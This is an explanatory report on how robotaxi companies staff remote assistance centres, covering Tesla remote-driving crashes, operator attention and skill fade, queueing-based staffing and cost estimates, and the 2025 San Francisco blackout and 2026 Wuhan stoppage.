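Tesla's operators can make a different kind of mistake because they can steer. By October 2026 Tesla had reported to NHTSA five crashes in which a remote operator had taken control. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) includes Tesla's descriptions of the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* covers all five.

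| Date and place | Why the operator took over | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after climbing a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car was stuck in a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
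| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Not reported; the car was in an alley between a pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 mph |

Lambert (2026) points out in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. This isn't evidence of how skilled the operators are, because companies file these reports only when there is a crash. Five crashes would be a rate of one in ten if Tesla's operators had taken control 50 times, but one in 10,000 if they had done so 50,000 times. Tesla doesn't publish the number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate.

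In all five crashes the car hit something stationary, and in at least three the operator was trying to get it out of an awkward spot, so the operators probably had more trouble judging the space around the car than reacting to traffic. Network delay could have contributed to the two faster crashes, because a car travels about 1.2 metres in 300 milliseconds at 9 miles per hour, but only 13 centimetres at 1 mile per hour.

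Low speed limited the damage. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car has a limit of 2 miles per hour, and a car moving at 9 carries about 20 times as much kinetic energy as one moving at 2. But a slower car blocks the road for longer, taking about 34 seconds to cover 30 metres at 2 miles per hour, compared with 7 seconds at 10. The higher limit of 10 miles per hour makes sense if traffic is approaching fast, but there was little reason to use it next to a fence.

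Tesla first entered "Remote" as the driver type in the Houston report. A search of that field alone would have missed the two earlier crashes, which were also the fastest, so anyone looking for crashes involving remote drivers also needs to read the descriptions.

### How quickly and how well people understand a scene

No company has published the error rate of its remote staff. Senator Markey asked all seven companies for details of any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported none, Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question. The best available measurements come from laboratory experiments with volunteers, who lacked a remote assistant's training and tools.

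Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people 24 animated clips each of traffic on a three-lane road. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars on an overhead view of the road and estimated each car's speed relative to their own. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

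An agent may therefore need less time to work out where the cones are than to judge whether a car can merge into moving traffic. But the experiment used ordinary traffic, and a stranded robotaxi often faces an unusual situation. Agents can rewind the video and see what the car has recognised, which should help, but they must also decide what to do.

Koopman's estimate that a newcomer to a chaotic scene needs 45 seconds or a minute is compatible with Waymo's average response time of "a matter of seconds", because that average includes very simple requests. If 95 simple requests took 7 seconds each and five hard ones took 67 seconds each, the average would be 10 seconds.

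Accuracy also depends on what people expect to see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If most of the buses that agents check are parked or have their signals off, agents may come to expect the answer "No" and look less carefully. Waymo hasn't said how often the answer is "Yes", so this is only a possible explanation for the mistake in Austin.

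Pressure to answer quickly could make such mistakes more likely. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional also tracks how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Timing agents is reasonable for a question about a dirty cabin, but saving time on a dangerous request is worth very little. Ten extra seconds of an agent paid $30 an hour cost about 8 cents. At an average cost of $10,000 per wrong answer, as in the earlier dark-junction example, the extra time pays for itself if it reduces the chance of error by just one in 120,000. The passenger's extra wait raises that threshold somewhat, but companies should still exclude the most dangerous requests from handling-time targets.

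Tired agents may also look less carefully, and shift schedules vary widely between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's agents take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. Waymo's agents can log out when they are tired, and the system immediately stops sending them work. May Mobility's schedule looks safer than Aurora's, though a 12-hour shift with few requests may be less tiring than a short, busy one, and neither company publishes errors by hour of the shift.

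### Harder work and less practice

An automated first tier would change which cases people see. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, considers a similar change in industrial control rooms. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then step in when something unusual happens, using skills that have faded from disuse. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they gained by running it manually, which their successors won't have.

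A made-up example shows how far this applies to a remote centre. Suppose agents work 50 shifts a day and receive 10,000 requests, of which 200 are hard, so an agent handles 200 requests per shift, four of them hard. An automated first tier then settles 8,000 of the routine requests, and the company cuts the shifts to ten. An agent still handles 200 requests per shift, but now 20 are hard. If a routine request takes 30 seconds and a hard one takes five minutes, the agent's busy time rises from 118 to 190 minutes per shift.

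As Bainbridge argued, the agents' work in this example becomes harder. But each agent also gets five times as much practice with hard cases, because fewer people share them. Hard cases also rise from 2% to 10% of what agents see, and Wolfe and colleagues' experiment suggests that people miss fewer dangerous things when those things are more common. Removing routine requests could therefore make agents better at handling the remaining ones, if they have enough time and rest.

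Agents can still get little practice with a particular kind of hard case. If one of the 200 hard requests each day is about a school bus, each of the ten agents gets such a request once in ten shifts on average. If the company had kept all 50 shifts, it would be once in fifty. Agents also lose practice with a situation if the car improves enough that it no longer needs help with it. Motional's agents now spend far less of their time on static obstacles than they did in 2022, so a new agent may have little experience when an unusual obstacle comes up.

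The argument applies most strongly to remote driving. Tesla's operators take control only when everything else has failed, so they may get the least practice at the task where they can do the most damage. The argument also applies to Waymo's tool for stopped cars, which its agents had used only in training as of February 2026.

Most remote staff have driven cars themselves, so they still have the kind of skill that Bainbridge feared later operators would lack. Tesla looks for people with ride-hailing or similar experience, and Aurora has retrained some of its former truck drivers. Driving experience helps them understand what is happening on a street, but it doesn't teach them to judge a gap from camera images.

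#### Lessons from drones

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former US Navy fighter pilot, compares robotaxi centres with the early use of military drones. As a doctoral student, she was among the first to study how to improve the remote supervision of drones, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility*. In Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), she warns that a communication delay or a stressed remote operator could lead to deaths.

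The warning about delay applies mainly to remote driving, because a robotaxi that needs advice can usually stop on the road while the operator thinks, which a drone in flight can't do. Stress is a more general problem. In the invented example above, the first tier removes most of the easy requests that used to give agents a rest between hard ones, so an agent may go straight from a collision to a question about a school bus.

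Cummings also saw military aircraft accidents caused by misunderstandings between pilots and their computers. "You're not sure who's in control", she says in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026). Remote assistance can create a similar confusion, in which the agent and the car each rely on the other to catch mistakes. An agent who knows that the car rejects unsafe advice may answer less carefully, while the car may accept the answer as the information it lacked. Nobody has shown that this happened in Austin, but companies could reduce the risk by telling agents which of their answers the car can check and which it will accept unchecked.

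#### Keeping people in practice

Simulators are the most obvious way to give operators the practice they lack. Waymo trains its agents on replays of real events and recertifies them every six months. Tesla's operators must pass simulations of real-world cases before they start work.

Replays are also a much better way to find weak agents than random checks of their work. In the invented centre with a first tier, one request in 2,000 is about a school bus, so a team leader who checks 20 random requests from an agent each month would see one about every eight years. An agent who misses one active bus signal in twenty would have a 92% chance of missing at least one in a set of 50 replays.

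Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. Recorded events partly solve this problem, since they include things that surprised the company, but they can't prepare agents for surprises that haven't happened yet. People may also be more careful when they know they are being tested, so a company could mix replays into the ordinary queue without telling agents which ones they are. The software would have to keep answers to replays from reaching real cars, and stop sending replays whenever real cars were waiting.

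Another remedy is to give people some of the routine requests that the first tier could settle. If the invented company sent 400 of the 8,000 requests to its ten agents, each would get 40 more per shift, or about 20 minutes of work. Agents would keep seeing what ordinary roadworks and parked buses look like, and the company could compare their answers with the software's. The extra work is manageable on a quiet day, though these passengers would wait longer for an answer. On a busy day, the software should handle the routine requests.

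Routine requests involve no steering, so they would not help Tesla's operators practise remote driving. The operators would need regular sessions on a closed course, with kerbs, poles and parked cars close enough to hit.

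## How many operators a fleet needs on an ordinary day

A company can estimate how many operators it needs from how often its cars ask for help, how long each request takes, and how long a car may wait for an answer. The method depends on whether each operator looks after particular cars or all operators answer requests from a shared queue. Robotaxi companies do not disclose their request rates, so the examples below use an invented fleet.

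### Operators who attend to cars in turn

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably well without attention. Interaction effort (IE) is, roughly, the time a person then has to spend on it. One robot takes up a share IE / (IE + NT) of the person's time, and the fan-out is the inverse of that share:

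FO = (IE + NT) / IE

If a car drives alone for 59 minutes and then occupies an operator for one minute, the fan-out is 60. According to Vogt, Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, which corresponds to a fan-out of 25 to 50.

When a remote driver does all the driving, neglect tolerance is close to zero and fan-out is close to 1, so remote driving saves little labour. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulates a trucking business in which 125 remote drivers replace 250 ordinary ones, or one for every two trucks. This saving depends on remote drivers switching to another truck between trips.

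A higher fan-out is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down can increase its neglect tolerance. A taxi driving at half speed might need help half as often per hour, which would double the fan-out, but it would also complete fewer trips.

The formula also tends to overestimate how many robots one operator can handle, because interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows. *Fan-out*, a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood based on experiments with simulated robots, divides interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation again, working out what to do, and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with more robots to review, and understanding a situation again takes longer when the robots face more varied problems. Giving the command took only a small part of the time. In a remote centre, software can choose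 the next car, but the operator still has to make sense of an unfamiliar street every time. A tool that helps operators understand the scene should therefore save more time than one that helps them draw a path faster.

Fan-out also doesn't account for waiting. An operator with 60 of these cars could keep up only if requests for help came exactly a minute apart. Calculating the effect of overlapping requests requires queueing theory.

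### Operators who share a queue

In *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, a 2025 report from the US research organisation MITRE, Rudin, Lettie and colleagues conclude that a centre needs more staff if it assigns particular vehicles to each operator, and that the number of operators then grows in proportion to the fleet. If operators share a queue, as Waymo's agents do, the same staff can support more cars.

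A queue calculation starts with the offered load, a, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the handling time in hours. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes one minute to handle, the load is 3,000 × 1/60 = 50, so 50 operators are busy on average. But 50 operators would not be enough, because they could never catch up after a busy spell and the queue would tend to grow.

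The Erlang C formula gives the chance that a request has to wait because every operator is busy. It is named after A. K. Erlang, who developed it for telephone exchanges, and call centres still use it. For s operators, in the form given by van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, it is

C = (aˢ/s!) / [(1 − a/s) × (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ⁻¹/(s − 1)!) + aˢ/s!]

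Here s! means s × (s − 1) × … × 1. With a load of 1 and two operators, the top of the fraction is 1/2 and the bottom is 1/2 × (1 + 1) + 1/2 = 3/2, so one request in three has to wait. The average wait, counting requests that don't wait at all, is C × h / (s − a), where h is the handling time. With a handling time of one minute, the average wait in this example is 20 seconds.

The formula is tedious to work out by hand for a large centre, but a simple rule comes close:

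s = a + β√a

The first term covers the average work and the second is a reserve for busy moments. The reserve depends on the square root of the load because that is how much the number of requests in progress typically varies. With a load of 50, the number is usually within about seven of the average (√50 ≈ 7.1). The company chooses β according to how many requests it is willing to keep waiting. For large centres, van Leeuwaarden and colleagues give the share that waits as

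1 / (1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β))

where φ(β) is the height of the standard bell curve at β and Φ(β) is the area under the curve to the left of β. A β of 0.5 makes about half of all requests wait, 1.06 makes one in five wait, and 2.4 makes about one in a hundred wait.

#### The assumptions

Most importantly, these formulas assume that requests are independent, meaning that one car's request does not make another's more likely. This is reasonable when a delivery van blocks one car and oddly placed cones stop another across town, but not when a power cut turns off a city's traffic signals. The results below therefore apply only to ordinary days.

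Even on an ordinary day, some requests may arrive in batches. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) studies a proposed system in which a car that expects trouble sends many simulated versions of the scene to many operators at once. The number of operators needed grows more slowly than the number of cars asking for help, but in proportion to the size of the batches. For peak-hour traffic, the paper estimates that New York needs 2.5 times as many operators as Phoenix for three times the mileage.

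Daw and colleagues also warn that a centre will always be understaffed if it treats batches simply as a higher rate of single requests. By their approximation, if the load were still 50 but requests came in groups of seven, the reserve would need to be about twice as large. Ten robotaxis stopping at the same roadworks within a minute would have a similar effect.

Erlang C also assumes a spread of handling times in which 63% of requests take less than the average and 5% take more than three times the average. This seems to fit remote assistance, which has many quick confirmations and occasional long cases, although no company has published its distribution of handling times. The formula assumes a steady request rate too, so a company should repeat the calculation for each part of the day.

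Erlang C also assumes that every request stays in the queue until someone answers it. Waymo's cars often withdraw their requests, so Erlang C would overstate waiting times. The load still has to include any time agents spend on withdrawn requests.

Some requests cannot wait at all. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, consider cars merging onto a highway, where help that comes ten seconds late is useless. They use a related formula, Erlang B, in which a request is lost if no operator is free. A fleet with 58 operators and a load of 50 would lose 3.2% of requests.

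Hickert and colleagues used sensor data to reconstruct a day of traffic at 1,097 merge points in three California counties. A person at a remote centre supervised a merge whenever a collision was physically possible. The centre needed over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in every car. This result is encouraging because the supervisors step in without waiting for the car to notice a problem. But the study covers only merges, which are short and happen at known places, so a centre could not watch for every kind of danger with so few people.

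### A fleet of 3,000 cars

Suppose the company with 3,000 cars accepts that about one request in five has to wait. The square-root rule gives 50 + 1.06 × 7.07 = 57.5, or 58 operators after rounding up. The rule works well here, since the exact Erlang C formula shows 19.4% of requests waiting with 58 operators and 24.6% with 57. Each operator supports about 52 cars, compared with 60 under the fan-out formula.

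Requests that have to wait are answered after 7.5 seconds on average, and only 1.4% of all requests wait more than 20 seconds. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) gives a typical call-centre target of answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds, which 54 operators could meet. If the company wanted no more than 1% of requests to wait at all, it would need 68 operators instead of 58, an increase of 17%.

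Larger fleets need fewer operators per car. In this table, each car still needs help once an hour for one minute, and the company rounds up the rule's result.

| Cars in service | Load | Square-root rule | Operators | Share that waits, by exact Erlang C | Cars per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 2.1 | 3 | 9% | 20 |
| 600 | 10 | 13.4 | 14 | 17% | 43 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 57.5 | 58 | 19% | 52 |
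| 30,000 | 500 | 523.7 | 524 | 20% | 57 |

A company that grows from 60 cars to 3,000 could therefore report that each operator supports more than twice as many cars, even if neither the cars nor the operators had improved. Growing further, from 3,000 to 30,000 cars, adds only five cars per operator, and the total cannot exceed 60 per operator unless the cars request help less often or the requests take less time.

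Operators in larger fleets also get less rest. They are busy 71% of the time in the 600-car fleet, 86% in the 3,000-car fleet and 95% in the 30,000-car fleet. Nobody can look carefully at street scenes for 57 minutes of every hour, so a large company should set a limit on busy time as well as on waiting. At a limit of 80%, the 3,000-car fleet would need 63 operators instead of 58, and the 30,000-car fleet would need 625 instead of 524.

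Queueing formulas cannot supply such a limit, because they assume that operators are equally fast and accurate however busy they are. Rudin and colleagues conclude that there is no single best ratio and that each centre has to test its own. A centre can measure how often its operators' workload becomes excessive, or raise the number of vehicles per operator until failures appear. US regulators similarly let a commercial drone company propose a ratio and demonstrate it in flight tests, without having to explain the calculation behind it. A robotaxi company would do better to use replayed requests to find the ratio at which failures appear, since failures on the road could hurt someone.

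Hospitals have studied the same trade-off for much longer. In one study that Rudin and colleagues describe, hospitals with eight patients per nurse had the lowest costs and the highest mortality, and mortality fell as the number of patients per nurse fell to four. These numbers don't apply to robotaxis, most of which don't need continuous attention as patients do, but the study is a good reason to measure errors as well as waiting times when raising the number of vehicles per operator.

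### When software closes most of the requests

If the company adds an automated first tier with a closure rate of 80%, 600 of the 3,000 requests an hour still reach a person. If these average one minute each, as requests did before, the load falls from 50 to 10, and 14 operators are enough, each supporting 214 cars.

But the software will probably close the easy requests. Suppose the 2,400 it closes used to take operators 30 seconds each and the other 600 take three minutes each. Without the software, the total is still 3,000 minutes, but closing 80% of the requests removes only 40% of the work. The load falls to 30, and the company needs about 36 operators.

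| | Requests reaching people per hour | Average handling time | Load | Operators | Cars per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No first tier | 3,000 | 1 minute | 50 | 58 | 52 |
| 80% closed, typical cases remain | 600 | 1 minute | 10 | 14 | 214 |
| 80% closed, hard cases remain | 600 | 3 minutes | 30 | 36 | 83 |

An 80% closure rate therefore reduces the number of operators needed by 38%. With 36 operators, 21.2% of requests wait, so a company with a strict limit of 20% would need 37 operators and save slightly less.

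This comparison still overstates the benefit of the first tier. About one request in five waits in both centres, but the wait is longer when the requests ahead take longer to handle. With 58 operators and one-minute requests, a car that has to wait does so for 7.5 seconds on average. With 36 operators and three-minute requests, the average is 30 seconds. To keep the share of requests waiting more than 20 seconds at the original 1.4%, the company would need 41 operators, which reduces the saving to 29%.

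A company that wants to predict its savings should therefore measure how many minutes of work the software removes rather than how many requests it closes. Before relying on the software, the company can run it in a background trial and add up the time people spend on the requests it would have closed.

If better tools or summaries cut the handling time of every request from 60 seconds to 30, the load would fall to 25 and the company would need 31 operators. This change would save more staff than the first tier that closes 80% of requests, and a person would still decide every case. A summary that saves only five seconds per request would have a much smaller effect.

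### Dividing the pool

These calculations assume that any operator can take any request. If the company divides its operators into separate teams, one team may have a queue while another has nothing to do.

Suppose the centre with the first tier and a load of 30 has its 3,000 cars spread evenly over three cities. One pool for all three needs about 36 operators. If each city has its own team, each team has a load of 10 and needs 14 operators, or 42 in total. With only 12 operators in each city, the total would stay at 36, but the share of requests that wait would rise from the single pool's 21% to 45%, and the average wait from 6 seconds to 40. If all 42 operators worked in one pool, only 2.5% of requests would wait.

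Dividing operators by certificate has the same effect. If requests were split equally among school buses, construction sites and blocked lanes, and each operator was certified for only one of these, the company would again need 42 operators. Waymo's agents need a certificate for each type of request, so the number of extra operators it needs depends on how many certificates a typical agent holds.

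In the most extreme division, each of the original 58 operators would look after their own 52 cars and never help with anyone else's. By the same formula, 86% of requests would wait, and the average wait would be about six minutes instead of 1.5 seconds. The real wait would be somewhat shorter, because a car that is already waiting sends no further requests. For only one request in five to wait, each operator could have just 12 cars, and the company would need 250 operators.

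Hickert and colleagues also find that pooling supervisors across counties reduces the number needed. They chose three neighbouring counties partly because their laws and driving conditions would be similar. The main argument against one very large pool is that an operator who knows Phoenix may take longer over a request from Boston, and the added time could cancel the benefit of sharing. In the three-city example, pooling saves one operator in seven. If working across cities raised the average handling time from 3 minutes to 3.5, the load would rise to 35 and the pool would need about 42 operators, the same as three separate teams.

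A company can get much of the benefit without training everyone for everything. Rudin and colleagues recommend floating staff who can move between teams, as nurses do at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each of the three cities could keep a core team, while a few floating operators worked wherever there was a queue. But a serious collision may occupy a specialist for an hour, so a company should probably keep some specialists free, even if they are often idle.

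### From seats to staff

The 58 operators are the people on duty at any one time, so the company has to employ many more. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one seat around the clock takes 168/40 = 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. Staffing all 58 seats takes at least 244 people. The company then employs one operator for every 12 cars, although it can accurately report 52 cars per operator on duty.

The number is a minimum because it doesn't account for holidays, illness, training or breaks. If the company followed May Mobility's schedule of a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, it would need 66 people on shift to keep 58 at their screens, and 276 employees in all.

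Lower demand at night reduces the number of staff the company needs. If only 600 cars were on the road for half of each day, 14 operators would be enough for those hours. The company would then need about 151 people on 40-hour weeks instead of 244, before allowing for breaks and leave. It might also operate in several time zones, and a pool of operators serving cities in both California and New York has a longer but flatter peak than one serving either city alone.

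### Goodall's national estimate

Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, used Erlang C to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle there drove itself. Goodall took the number of vehicles from travel surveys. On a Friday, about 25.3 million vehicles are on the road in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift.

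Goodall had no data on requests, so the estimate uses disengagements from California road tests. A disengagement occurs when the automation fails or the test driver takes over for safety. Waymo reported one for every 17,847 kilometres in 2018, or one every 397 hours at the average US driving speed of 45 kilometres an hour.

The target was also unusually strict. A car should have to wait for help no more often than a human driver becomes incapacitated. For that rate, Goodall used the figure for airline pilots, 2.32 medical events per 10 million hours. A car that needs help once every 397 hours meets the target if only about one request in 11,000 has to wait.

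If each request takes five minutes, requests keep an average of about 5,300 operators busy during the day shift and 3,700 during the night shift, or 9,000 in total. Operators work 12-hour shifts, four days on and four days off, so each seat needs two people per shift. This doubles the total to about 18,000 operators, and the reserve for busy moments brings it to 19,072.

| Average time between requests from one car | 1 minute per request | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
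|---|---|---|---|
| 397 hours (Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate) | 4,074 | 19,072 | 37,538 |
| 44 hours (Waymo's 2017 disengagement rate) | 34,126 | 166,328 | 330,628 |
| 1 hour | 1,445,392 | 7,193,604 | 14,371,422 |

Goodall tested failure rates from one in a hundred to one in a billion, and the strictest needed only 6.3% more operators than the loosest. The difference is small because the load is enormous, and under the square-root rule the number of spare operators grows only with the square root of the load. The invented fleet of 3,000 cars is far too small to benefit in the same way. It would need 17% more operators just to cut the share of requests that wait from one in five to one in a hundred.

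However, no country would have a single pool of operators for all its cars. If ten equal companies each had their own pool, the reserve would be about three times as large, but the total would rise only from about 19,000 to about 21,000. Goodall's assumption of a single pool therefore has little effect on the total.

The request rate matters far more, and disengagement rates are a poor substitute for it. Goodall acknowledges that test drivers started some of the disengagements and that future cars may request help more often than the reports suggest. As a rough comparison, Cruise's test cars disengaged about once every 5,200 miles in 2018, while its driverless cars later started a remote session every 2.5 to 5 miles, more than 1,000 times as often. Part of the gap comes from quick confirmations, which a test driver would not have needed to record.

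The estimate of 19,072 is therefore much too low for cars that request help as Cruise's did. If every car requested one minute of help every hour, as in the invented fleet, the country would need about 1.4 million operators. At five minutes per request, it would need 7.2 million, more than the 4.4 million people who then drove for a living. However, people in their own cars do most of the driving in the estimate, so even 7.2 million operators would replace a great deal of unpaid work.

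Goodall later pointed out in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) that the estimated 19,072 operators could not serve all the cars at once.

### What an operator costs per car-hour

If an operator costs $30 an hour, remote assistance costs $10 for every hour a car is in service when each operator covers three cars. It costs 70 cents with 43 cars per operator and 15 cents with 200.

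Going from 3 cars per operator to 43 saves $9.30 per car-hour, which can decide whether the business is viable. Going from 43 to 200 adds more cars per operator but saves only another 55 cents. Beyond 200, replacing every operator with software would save at most 15 cents. A taxi driver on the same pay would cost $30 per car-hour, so a company with 43 cars per operator has eliminated 98% of that cost.

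Saving only 55 cents per car-hour would be worth about $64 million a year in a fleet of 20,000 cars, each in service for 16 hours a day. That could easily pay for a team of engineers, though the same engineers might save more by working on something else.

The staff savings from an automated first tier have to cover the cost of its computing, checking and mistakes. In the invented fleet, reducing the staff from 58 to 36 saves $660 an hour, or 22 cents per car-hour. This is 27.5 cents for each of the 2,400 requests that the software closes each hour.

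Checking the requests that the software closes could use up much of the saving. If a review takes two minutes, it costs $1, so reviewing one closed request in 20 would cost $120 an hour, or 18% of the saving. Reviewing one in four would cost $600 an hour and leave almost nothing. Mistakes could cost even more. At 2,400 requests an hour, the software would close 36,000 in 15 hours, and one additional $10,000 mistake among them would cancel the entire saving for that period.

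Saving labour is therefore a weak reason to let software answer risky requests. It is a stronger reason in situations like the delivery van, where a mistake costs little, because the company can keep most of the 27.5 cents.

Faster answers may be worth more than the savings on operators. If each of the 2,400 requests the software closes per hour used to hold up a car for 30 seconds, and the software answers almost at once, the fleet regains up to 20 car-hours every hour, equivalent to adding up to 20 cars to the fleet of 3,000. If a car earns $40 an hour, the gain is worth up to $800 an hour, more than the $660 saved on operators. The real gain would be smaller because cars that ask for help early often keep moving while they wait, and some have no passenger at the time.

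The figures also show that a company saves little by making its cars request help less often. Koopman notes that unnecessary requests take more staff and may delay trips, while a car that fails to request help when it needs it risks doing something dangerous. A one-minute request costs 50 cents in operator time, so if suppressing 20,000 such requests led to a single $10,000 mistake, the mistake would cancel the savings.

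Other costs soon matter more than the cost of operators. George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* found that the competitiveness of robotaxis depends largely on how fully the company uses its cars and how far they drive each year. It estimates that a shift to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76%. At one operator for every 43 cars, remote assistance would probably account for only a small share of the remaining jobs.

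Suppose a car costs $100 a day whether or not it carries anyone. If it works ten hours a day, that is $10 per hour of service. Working two more hours a day would lower this to $8.33. The saving of $1.67 per hour is three times what the company would save by going from 43 cars per operator to 200.

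## What happens when many cars ask at once

Staffing formulas for an ordinary day, such as Erlang C, do not cover a power cut, when every car in the area meets dark traffic signals at about the same time. Other events can also affect many cars at once, and extra operators help in only some of these events.

| Common cause | Why many cars stop or ask | Would more operators help? |
|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Signals go dark across a district | Yes, if the phone network still works |
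| Flood or storm | Water blocks roads and rain obscures the sensors | Partly, because some cars have no safe way out |
| Phone network fault | Cars lose contact with the centre | No |
| Large event | Crowds and closed streets block the usual routes | Yes, unless the crowd also overloads the phone network |
| Faulty software release | Every updated car has the same fault | Only if the cars can still act on advice |

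### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that the outage began at about 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, although some traffic signals were already dark at noon. The times below come from Waymo's account to the California Public Utilities Commission and from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), which draws on the mayor's text messages.

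| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have power cuts |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells the San Francisco Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 pm | Requests rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive that a car is blocking a fire truck |
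| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that the reported locations are clear |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

The delays came from the confirmations that Waymo's cars sometimes wait for at dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. They had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but sent more requests than the agents could answer promptly.

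Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some accounts of the blackout, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), wrongly give the number of stops as the number of cars. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for advice at a dark signal.

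Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stops, calling it a trade secret, but released it three weeks later. It has not published how long the stops lasted.

#### Why the surge came at five o'clock

The requests surged about two hours after the power cut peaked, so the number of dark signals cannot fully explain the timing. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the city's supervisors that the scale of the blackout and the cars' caution at fully dark signals together caused the problem as evening came, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The sun set just before 5 pm that day, and unlit junctions may have been harder for the cars to interpret, although Waymo has not given this as a reason.

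Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, gave a different account of the afternoon, testifying that trouble with the cars started almost immediately. Both accounts could be right, because one badly placed car can obstruct a fire crew while the remote centre is still answering requests promptly.

#### The effect on emergency services

One Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to a San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of a hearing on 2 March 2026. Others blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. First responders moved at least two cars themselves.

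The city also had trouble reporting blocked roads to Waymo, even when a car was in the way of an ambulance or a fire truck. Its dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too. The mayor ended up texting locations to the company's co-chief executive.

Waymo could have suspended the service earlier. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, said the company did not immediately cancel trips because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations. That rule is sensible when one car has a problem, but in a blackout every trip that continues may add another request to the queue.

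#### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. At the hearing, Waymo said it had given hotline dispatchers more training, created a system for prioritising problems and improved its ability to add staff. Cooper could not say how many people the company had hired for surges.

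These changes address the cause of the December queue, but they would help less in other emergencies. Koopman says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, damage roads and disable the phone network at once, and marking a blackout on the map would solve only part of that problem.

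### The stoppage in Wuhan

More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Caixin Global (2026) puts the start at 8:57 pm. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads and that some passengers spent up to two hours inside. Police reported no injuries, but there were minor collisions, and online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

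A passenger named Lu was stuck in the middle of the Third Ring Road while trucks sped past on both sides. According to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, the system repeatedly hung up when Lu called the number on the car's screen, and Lu eventually reached customer service through another number.

The police blamed a "system failure", but neither Baidu nor the government has published the details, so it is unclear whether the cars requested help or could have followed any advice. If the fault was in the cars' own software, having many more operators might have made no difference.

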